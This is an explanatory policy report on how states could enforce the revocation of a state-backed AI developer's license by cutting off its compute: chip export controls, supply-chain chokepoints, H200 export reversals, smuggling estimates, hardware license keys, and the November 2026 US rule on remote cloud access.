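# Cutting off compute to enforce the revocation of a state-backed AI developer's license

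## What does cutting off a developer's compute involve?

A compute cutoff is an attempt by outsiders to stop or slow an artificial intelligence (AI) developer by denying it computing capacity, or "compute". Compute here covers the specialized chips used to train and run large AI models, whether the developer owns them or rents them from a data center. A cutoff can also include withdrawing the technical support that keeps the chips working. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. The same method could also be used to enforce an international regulator's decision against a company whose own government protects it.

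In a hypothetical case, several dozen states have agreed that nobody may build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, without a license from a common regime. One licensed developer owns 100,000 leading AI chips in its home country, rents another 40,000 from cloud companies abroad, and receives about 60,000 new ones a year. Inspectors find that it has trained a model without the required approval, and the regime revokes its license. The developer's government should close it down but refuses. That government pays for the data centers and regards the models as vital to national security. The other members (the enforcing states) have no police in the country, so they must work out what they can do from outside.

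A refusal of this kind is easy to imagine. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues against building AI that rivals human abilities across the board. It describes a race in which people answer any proposal to stop by saying that rivals will rush ahead, so nobody feels able to stop alone.

No regime exists for cutting off a developer's compute to enforce a license revocation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) places the international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but concede that the political will for it is missing. Evidence about how a cutoff would work therefore has to come from export controls, chip designs and older embargoes.

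Proposals of this type focus on compute because the other ingredients of AI are hard to withhold. Trained models and algorithms are information, so they cross borders freely. Ansari gives three properties that set compute apart: large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers, and anyone can count the arithmetic operations a chip performs.

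### Three things called a license

The word "license" has three meanings in this field, and a cutoff involves all of them.

In the invented case, the regime revokes a developer license, which is its permission to build frontier AI. Revocation is a legal act and does not by itself switch anything off or stop any shipments.

An export license is a government's permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or for a given use. Each exporting state grants or refuses export licenses under its own law, so a developer whose own license has been revoked will still receive its next delivery of chips unless the exporting state blocks it.

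A license key is a signed, time-limited piece of data. Without it, a suitably built chip stops or slows down. The literature often calls this key a license too. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes "authorization licenses" that circuits inside the chip would check. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "offline licensing" because the chip can check the key without a live connection to its issuer.

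A developer could easily lose its developer license while chips awaiting shipment still have valid export licenses and the chips in its data centers hold keys that remain valid for months.

### AI chips and how to count them

An AI chip is a processor built for AI work in data centers. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them and outsources the manufacturing. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates the processors using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at around 90 percent. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory, and the finished chips are tested and installed in servers. Because so few firms work at each step, a handful of governments could plausibly stop the supply,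 although Scher and colleagues also note that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, by running an enormous amount of arithmetic over data. Inference means running the trained model, for instance to answer a user's question. Training with present methods needs much faster links between chips, but the same chips can do both, so a developer short of chips can move some from serving customers to research.

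Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count misleads. Analysts convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents: the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, with the same rated processing performance. The rating is a measure from US export rules called total processing performance, or TPP. Scher and colleagues give the formula as

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers multiplied)

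A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition, hence the factor of two. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of 15,824. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with less precise numbers. A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. The measure ignores memory and the links between chips. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think speed matters more overall, but two fleets with equal total TPP may still train models at different rates.

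*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. The invented developer's 140,000 chips would be about 0.7 percent of the total. They would still be conspicuous, because 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts around the clock.

### Stock and flow

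A developer's stock is the compute it already has, and its flow is the new compute it receives each year. In the hypothetical case, the stock is 140,000 H100-equivalents, including rented ones, and the flow is 60,000 a year.

Refusing export licenses stops new chips from reaching the developer but leaves it with the chips it already has. A year after the revocation, the developer has 140,000 chips instead of the 200,000 it had expected. The enforcing states can also withhold the machines that make chips, which matters more over the long run. Scher and colleagues treat chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips because an AI chip is typically used for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones for many.

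Remote access, the use of chips over a network, gets around a ban on shipments because the chips never move. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud-based access "a path of least resistance" for buyers shut out by controls on physical chips. If the enforcing states make their cloud companies drop the developer, it loses access to 40,000 chips as soon as the companies close its accounts, but the 100,000 chips at home keep running.

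Outsiders have less control over those chips. They can end support by withholding repairs, spare parts and updates to the firmware (the low-level software that operates a chip). Al Ramiah and colleagues list the loss of firmware updates and vendor support among the penalties for violators. But unsupported chips keep working, so the fleet shrinks only as parts fail and nobody replaces them.

Short of sabotage or force, chips that a developer owns can be disabled remotely only if they have a built-in off-switch, such as a license key that expires. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a firmware update could add a weak version of such a switch to chips already sold, but a developer that expects to be cut off has a strong reason not to install it.

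Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty must track down existing chips, even though the industry adds chips so quickly that today's stock will soon be small by comparison. They say the danger comes from the absolute number of chips outside control, whatever their share of the world total. That seems right for the invented case, because a fleet of 100,000 chips can train the same model whether the rest of the world owns 20 million or 100 million. The share matters more if the enforcing states only want to keep the developer behind its licensed competitors.

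### What would count as success

The enforcing states might want any of three results, and a tool that achieves one can fail badly at another.

The most ambitious goal is to halt all the developer's work, both training and running models. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues indicates how little compute that would leave. It lets people keep chips outside monitored sites only in clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025. By their arithmetic, which assumes 8-bit numbers and half the rated speed, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The draft prohibits training runs that reach that total, which is a little below what developers used for some near-frontier models of 2025. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 chips would take twelve days. That is one percent of what the invented developer owns, so a cutoff that took away 99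 percent of its owned chips would still not halt its work. Running a finished model generally takes far less compute than training it, and no embargo removes the weights from the developer's disks.

A more modest aim is to stop the developer from training the next generation of much larger models, while it keeps its existing models and continues to serve users. Suppose a next-generation model needs 10<sup>28</sup> operations, an illustrative figure. On the same assumptions, and with every chip devoted to a single run, the 100,000 owned chips would take a little over three years to train it. If the developer had also kept its rented chips and continued to receive deliveries, the run would have taken about twenty months. Cutting off both chips and cloud service would therefore roughly double the training time but not prevent the run from finishing.

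Better algorithms shorten even that delay. The treaty draft cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. If the developer keeps up with that trend, it can wait a year, start a run one third the size, and have an equally capable model about two years after the cutoff. Its licensed competitors benefit from the same trend, though, and are still buying chips.

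The enforcing states may instead want to increase the pressure on the government until it closes the developer or brings it back under the rules. Success then depends on a political decision, and chip counts are only indirect evidence about it. A cutoff could work without halting any of the developer's work if the government has other things to lose. It could also block the next generation of models and still fail if the government sees AI as a matter of survival, as Aguirre expects states in a race to do. Governments do not always act on the stakes they profess, so it is hard to know in advance how much pressure would make one yield.

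### Which proposals rely on denying compute

Several published proposals would deny access to compute, but they differ over whom to deny. The closest to the invented case is the certification scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). Domestic regulators would license frontier models (the suggested threshold is 10<sup>24</sup> operations), the firms that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 chips. Licensed data centers could not supply compute to unlicensed firms. An international organization would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies. Member states would refuse to import goods made with AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and they could also refuse to export specialized chips and other AI inputs to it.

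A government that shielded one developer would therefore put every AI company in the country at risk, which should give the others a reason to complain. Trager and colleagues would also let the organization certify only states that write these trade restrictions into their own law. States usually have to coordinate to punish a violator, and each would rather leave that to the others. Under this rule, punishment would be the default, and states would have to coordinate to avoid it. They admit that if a few large markets left, others could follow until the arrangement collapsed.

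Another gap is that the scheme covers only civilian AI, excluding systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. This matters a good deal for state-backed developers, because a government determined to save its developer could presumably take it over and declare the work military.

In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, two from 2025 include developer licensing without controls on chip exports. These are *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and a proposal by Aguirre. Both would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> operations and require a license from 10<sup>25</sup>. Both also call for advance approval of training runs and for kill switches in the hardware, and Miotti and colleagues add identity checks on the customers of compute providers. These plans would mainly deny an unlicensed developer permission and the use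 of chips already installed. That is a strong position if the switches exist and work, but otherwise the developer can keep buying chips. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis when a violation is detected and leave open what the response should be.

The "pause button" plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues has the widest range of tools that could single out one company. Governments would refuse export licenses to flagged buyers and cap the number of chips that manufacturers produce. Cloud providers would check who their large customers are and turn away those without approval. The authority that issues license keys for chips could refuse to renew them if a chip moved to a prohibited country or had links to a disallowed actor. The plan is meant to stop training runs above a set size, so it would need some changes to enforce the loss of a developer's license. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not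 assume that the technology or the politics are ready. Ansari finds that enforcement mechanisms built into hardware are among the least mature of those that treaties would need.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is aimed mainly at states that don't join. Exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to them would face a presumption of denial, and even ordinary advanced chips would need authorization. The draft makes a ban on renting chips to outsiders optional, because inspectors would already be monitoring the chips in member states. Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval, but equipment sales would not, since a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw.

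This scheme doesn't fit the hypothetical developer well, because the developer's government is a member that disobeys. That country would keep receiving chips by default until the treaty's executive council found a violation. The council could then order the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft lets it recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. But the council begins with two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus. If either of them were protecting the developer, it could apparently block the finding against itself. The other would then have to rely on a clause that lets any member take protective action on credible evidence.

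## Who can stop the supply of advanced chips, and how much still gets through?

The developer in the hypothetical case expects about 60,000 new AI chips a year. To block that supply, the enforcing states need legal authority over the companies that make the chips, or over something those companies need. Every stage of production is necessary to make an advanced chip, so a government that controls one stage can in principle hold up the finished product, at least until the buyer finds another source.

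### Chokepoints by country

| Stage | Main companies | Governments that could stop it | When deliveries would dry up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and sale | Nvidia | United States | Within weeks |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan; the United States through its rules on foreign goods | Within months, as chips in production run out |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea for the first two; the United States for Micron, and for the others through the same rules | Within months, as stocks of memory run out |
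| Lithography machines | ASML | The Netherlands; the United States through the same rules | After years, because installed machines keep working |

The timings are rough and assume that nobody has stockpiled.

Taiwan is in the strongest position to cut off supply. Besides fabricating most advanced processors, TSMC dominates the packaging used in leading AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of similar scale or yield. Cutting off memory would require both South Korea and the United States, because a buyer turned away by the Korean companies could go to Micron. Chip designs are information, and Chinese companies have their own, so the American advantage in design is that Nvidia's chips are better and Nvidia decides who gets them.

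Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could, in the worst case, halt production of new AI chips altogether. They assess only whether this is technically feasible. The enforcing states, however, want chips to keep flowing to everyone except one developer. That is harder to arrange than a general halt, and most of the difficulty comes from the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that Koopmanschap and Barten set aside.

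### How a denial works in law

Supplier states would have to enforce the revocation with their existing export laws. American law has the longest reach and offers three main tools.

One tool is the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies and organizations kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Suppliers need an export license to send a listed company the goods its entry covers, and BIS usually refuses to grant one. BIS listed the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2019. This tool looks most like a revocation, because each listing names a single company.

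BIS can also require an export license for a type of product, whoever the buyer is. It did this for advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling. Officials refuse nearly all license applications under a presumption of denial, but weigh each one under case-by-case review. BIS can switch between the two policies without asking Congress, so it can quickly allow or block sales.

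The foreign direct product rule extends both tools to goods made abroad. Suppose TSMC makes a processor in Taiwan for a Chinese company, and the processor never enters the United States. If the plant uses American software or equipment, as every advanced plant does, the United States can still treat the processor as subject to its law. TSMC then needs an American export license to deliver it to a restricted buyer. TSMC complies because it cannot run its plants without American software and equipment, and because its biggest customers are American.

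Other supplier countries also have export laws. Taiwan, for example, added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own blacklist in 2025. But no other government claims as much authority over foreign factories as the United States does, so a coalition without it would have to piece together authority over each stage of chip production.

### Whose cooperation each target requires

The United States could do a good deal alone to cut off a Chinese developer. It has direct jurisdiction over Nvidia and can reach TSMC, the memory makers and ASML through its rules on foreign goods. But American officials cannot police factories and ports abroad, so the United States still needs help from those suppliers' governments and from the countries that chips pass through on their way to China, such as Malaysia and Singapore. The suppliers would give up a fairly small market. According to Epoch AI's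 *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself, and 72 percent in the United States. China's share is low partly because of the export controls.

An American developer would be much harder to cut off. A sale by Nvidia to a company in Texas is not an export, so American export law does not apply, and Washington would be the government protecting the developer. The enforcing states would need Taiwan to stop TSMC's shipments, South Korea to withhold memory, and the Netherlands to withhold chipmaking machines. Taiwan could block most of the new supply, but it relies on the United States for its defense. TSMC also now fabricates some of Nvidia's processors in Arizona, where an order from Taipei would be hard to enforce. If the ban had to cover the whole United States, the suppliers would also lose the customers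 who buy most of the world's AI chips.

There is little direct evidence on how a chip cutoff would affect an American developer. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, which suggests that an equally severe cutoff would hurt less in the United States. But the estimate comes from tracing chips through whole economies, so it is a weak guide to what would happen to one AI company.

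A state with no advanced chip industry is the easiest to cut off, and the United States could probably do it without help. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that would have let the United States ration chips to much of the world. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would restrict chips everywhere first and then grant exemptions, with caps on how many chips a country could import. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes further requirements on where the chips could run and how their owners had to secure them. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

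The threat of such controls can itself cause damage. Malaysia has a large and growing data center industry but makes no leading AI chips. When new American limits looked possible in November 2026, banks held up about half of the financing deals for planned data centers there, according to banking executives cited in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). A state in that position could withstand a cutoff only if a larger state supplied it with chips. China would struggle to do so now, since its own developers wait more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. The United States could easily spare 60,000 chips, since that is about 0.3 percent of the world's stock.

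### Why the whole state becomes the target

Blacklisting one developer works only if nobody else in the country will buy chips for it. Its competitors might well refuse, but a government determined to save the developer can order chips through a ministry, a university or a state-owned cloud company. It can also take chips from companies that are still allowed to import them.

Diverting a small share of legally sold chips would be enough to supply a blacklisted developer. In 2026 the United States approved ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation behind the newest. Each company could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. If 6 percent of the combined allowance of one million chips were diverted to an eleventh, blacklisted company, it would receive 60,000 chips, as many as the invented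 developer expects in a year.

Export licenses for H200 chips require the seller to identify who will use the chips, restrict resale and prevent unauthorized remote use. The Institute for Security and Technology considers these conditions very hard to check inside China, where buyers can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide the real user. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found that Chinese public universities and research institutes obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of much larger contracts with little-known suppliers. That is too few chips to train a frontier model, but the same suppliers could provide more.

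The United States has already widened its chip restrictions from one company to a whole country. BIS blacklisted Huawei in 2019, and in 2022 it restricted advanced chips for every buyer in China. An enforcement campaign against a state-backed developer would probably have to widen in the same way, which would punish companies that had followed the rules. Trager and colleagues count on those companies to complain. It is unclear how much their complaints would matter in a country where the state directs the industry. Suppliers would also lose a whole market rather than one customer. Nvidia had 55 percent of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, according to an analyst cited by Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) in *Jensen Huang is back*.

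### The H200 reversals

A denial that might end next year puts less pressure on a government than one it expects to last. The H200 chip is the best recent test of how long a denial lasts. It is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts its processing performance at almost ten times the threshold in US export rules.

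The United States had already wavered over a weaker chip, the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within the export limits for China. BIS began requiring an export license for it in April 2025. The United States relented in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. That autumn President Trump refused to let China have a reduced version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. In December he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20.

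BIS put the decision into its rules on January 13, 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Applicants had to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders or exceed half the volume of comparable shipments to American users. The chips also had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which allowed the government to collect a 25 percent tariff on them. The Institute for Security and Technology cites an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s on these terms, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories would make that year.

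Very few H200s reached China at first. In July the BIS official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). By August the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). In early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China would not approve large imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

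That figure may be too high. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these products to China in the quarter ending October 25. That would be $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, but a year earlier an eight-chip H200 server cost more than $35,000 per chip on China's unofficial market. Nvidia may have booked some of the sales in other quarters, or the stockpile may be smaller than the two people believed.

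On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips to China. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The previous chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months to open the trade. He resigned on November 12 amid allegations of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and the board reinstated him eleven days later. In the meantime BIS issued a rule restricting the use of chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

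The invented developer's government could conclude from this that a denial of chips is open to bargaining. The American ban on chips of the H200's class lasted a little over three years and ended after trade talks, with a tariff attached. A government that expects to bargain has less reason to close its developer and more reason to wait for a good moment to trade. The American position was also unstable within the administration. China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) reports that in November 2026 senators wanted to question the Treasury and Commerce secretaries together, after reports that they differed over chip exports.

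The United States, however, kept refusing to sell China Blackwell chips while its policy on older ones changed. Congress could also make a denial harder to undo by writing it into law, and two House committees called for export-control legislation by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). A treaty among several supplier countries would be even harder to reverse, though each additional country is another government that might change its mind.

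A more serious problem for a cutoff is that Beijing might accept it, since it has already imposed a chip shortage on its own companies. Those companies badly wanted H200s, but the government kept most of them out because it did not want the industry to depend on American technology. By the end of October, an eight-chip server sold for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, three times the price a year before. A full cutoff would be harsher because it would also remove the supplies Chinese companies still had. Beijing let some H200s in, companies could rent computing abroad, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million weaker Nvidia cards that complied with the export rules.

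Repeated reversals also make the next denial of chips less effective. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an analyst who expects a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up the move to Chinese chips. The newspaper has an interest in saying so, but on the American side, the Institute for Security and Technology similarly warns that new conditions on sales can shorten how long China relies on American suppliers, and the controls have leverage only while that reliance lasts.

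### Smuggled chips

Smugglers also bring chips into China. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI compute in China and 3 percent of the world's. It is slightly more than the number of H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong.

Smuggled chips have to be diverted from a legitimate supply chain and then sold in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total at both stages. For the first, it gathered a dozen cases from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed servers on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed,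 a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the missing 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

Epoch AI's model discounts the cases for allegations that may prove false, then scales them up to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment has the larger effect. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diverted compute is detected, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because the evidence on chips is inconclusive. This side of the calculation gives a median of 530,000.

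For the resale side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. Reporters had found more than 70 sellers, many moving dozens of chips a month and some describing orders for thousands. Epoch assumes that 38 to 150 sellers operated in 2024, each handling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. The median estimate is 700,000 chips, with an even wider range.

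Epoch AI then averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. It acknowledges that averaging narrows the range. The two estimates rely on some of the same cases and press reports, so their errors are not independent, and the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range. The low end looks firmer than the high end. The known allegations alone come to nearly 300,000, and although some may not hold up, the authorities and the press probably haven't found everything. A report by the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025), had already collected accounts of single orders worth more than $100 million.

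In a later study, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so importers can declare them honestly there, while exporters have a strong reason to disguise them in Malaysia.

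Trade records also differ for reasons other than smuggling. For example, importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporters record where they sent them. The data are therefore consistent with smuggling but don't prove it. If the whole gap consisted of chips at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of Epoch AI's median for all routes.

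China as a whole remains short of chips, so the controls have kept its total well below what it would have bought. But smuggling could still supply a single developer that the government favors. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers brought in about 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 alone. A government that could steer one eighth of those to the invented developer would replace its entire flow of new chips.

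### What limits enforcement

Smuggling pays well, and the goods are compact. A server with eight H200s fits on a pallet and sells for about $900,000 in China, while one with Blackwell chips costs more than three times as much. Customs officers have to find these servers among an enormous volume of ordinary electronics.

Customs authorities sometimes intercept shipments. In June 2026 Malaysian customs seized 72 servers, worth about $13 million, that the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026; the headline value is in Singapore dollars). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) covers another seizure, in October. Together the two seizures amount to less than 1 percent of the gap that Juniewicz found for the two preceding years.

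Malaysia did not require a permit to ship American AI chips onward until 2025, when it introduced one under pressure from Washington. It now works with Singapore and the United States against smuggling, but it also wants its data center industry to grow. A crackdown can also move the trade to other countries, and C4ADS traced diverted shipments through Vietnam and India as well.

Sellers are another weak point because they profit from each sale and often cannot see where a chip goes after the first buyer. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's top lawyer under oath. One member, Gregory Meeks, said afterwards that the company had "no real person in charge" of export-control compliance (*Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say*, 2026). Two days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would require smaller cloud companies to verify the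 identity and location of the people using its chips (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026). Checks built into the chips might help more, if buyers accepted them.

Investigators mostly learn about smuggling after it has happened. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals, so detecting a scheme is easier than intercepting its shipments. Late detection is still a success for a prosecutor, but a much smaller one for the enforcing states, because the chips are already running in a country whose government will not return them. On November 29, 2026, seven months after Epoch AI published its estimate, White House adviser Kevin Hassett was still saying that Washington would tighten controls if it found that advanced chips had reached China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached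 China, Hassett Says* (2026).

An international regime could improve on this record by including the transit countries, which would leave smugglers with fewer routes. But it would also face a tougher opponent, because private brokers did most of the smuggling in Epoch AI's cases, whereas the government behind a state-backed developer could use its intelligence services and diplomatic shipments. The enforcing states could respond by selling fewer chips to any country from which they might be smuggled. Something like this began in November 2026, when at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia, according to an analyst cited by Kok and colleagues. The suspensions affected honest buyers as well as smugglers.

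## What happens when rented cloud computing is withdrawn?

Outsiders can cut off rented chips faster than any other kind because a cloud company holds them. The hypothetical developer could lose its 40,000 rented H100-equivalents within minutes, and its providers could rent them to other customers. Customs officers don't have to find a hidden shipment, and none of the rented machines are in the developer's home country, where its government could protect them.

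The developer still keeps whatever it has copied out. A trillion-parameter model's weights take up about two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive, so even a day's warning is enough to copy finished models to its own storage. Without warning, the developer could lose a training run in progress unless it had been saving copies elsewhere.

Withdrawing rented cloud computing delays the developer more if new chips have stopped arriving. For the illustrative training run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations, with the same assumptions about speed as before, losing the rented chips increases the time needed from about 20 months to 24 if deliveries continue. If the enforcing states have already stopped deliveries, the loss increases it from about 27 months to 38.

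The effect of a cloud cutoff depends partly on the developer's country. A developer in a state with few data centers may rent nearly all its compute, and closing its accounts could stop most of its work in a day. A foreign government could do much less to an American developer, because American companies such as Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave own much of the world's rentable AI compute, and the foreign government could only order data centers on its own soil to drop the developer. Chinese companies fall in between, and since November 2026 they have been the targets of the first large attempt at a cloud cutoff.

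### How Chinese companies came to rent abroad

American export controls cover companies based in China wherever they operate. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, needs an export license to put Nvidia's best chips in its own data center in Malaysia. But until November 2026 a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to ByteDance.

This gap came from a legal opinion. BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that view, an export happened when hardware or software moved, and a customer who used a distant machine moved neither.

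Chinese companies increasingly rented computing abroad after the 2022 chip controls. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, collects several examples. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 B200s, a type of Blackwell chip. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, or 2.3 times that of an H100, so Tencent's deal alone came to roughly 34,000 H100-equivalents, almost as much as the invented developer rents.

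These rentals were legal, and would have been legal in the United States too. Tan suggests that Chinese companies preferred third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside its own borders. Much of the capacity now being built in Southeast Asia is for Chinese customers, who have reserved it for five to seven years.

### The American rule of November 2026

BIS released a rule against these rentals in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on November 19. According to the agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) It is an interim final rule, meaning it applies immediately while the public can still comment, in this case until January 19, 2027.

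The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls the chips and does not treat the rental itself as an export. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, or passes it on abroad, needs an export license if they know that it will go to a data center supplying "significant" compute to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, as with a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. "Knowledge" in American export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot escape the rule by avoiding questions. BIS will review applications case by case.

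The threshold for "significant" is a total of 12,000,000 TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s (at 15,824 TPP each) or around 330 B200s. INF Tech's Indonesian cluster would be about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's Japanese one about 45 times.

A cluster just below the threshold is still useful. Under the assumptions above, 760 H100s running for a year could perform about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about 24 times the total at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits a training run. The same cluster would need more than 400 years for the run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations. The threshold would therefore keep a developer from training the next generation of models on one rented cluster, but it is much too high to halt the developer's work.

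BIS also anticipated that a provider might divide a large cluster among several buildings. The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The law firm advises operators with several sites to check whether those sites would count as linked, and to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

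The rule can also cover chips that left the United States years ago. If a data center bought them for local customers and later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold, that change of use requires an export license, even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase. Chips built into a foreign-made server are still covered. Morrison Foerster notes that they do not qualify for the exemption that American export rules often give to foreign products with only a small share of American parts.

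Data centers already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain an export license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is weaker than an order to close the accounts because it matters mainly to providers that want more American chips, though most do because AI chips go out of date in a few years. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable, so a provider with a long contract might prefer to dispute them.

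If the hypothetical developer knew its cloud access would end in ninety days, it would have time to train a model and save it to its own disks before its accounts closed. Its 40,000 rented chips could perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that period. An international regime that wanted to cut off cloud access quickly would have to allow a much shorter period, and would probably need cloud contracts that let the provider end service as soon as a customer lost its developer license.

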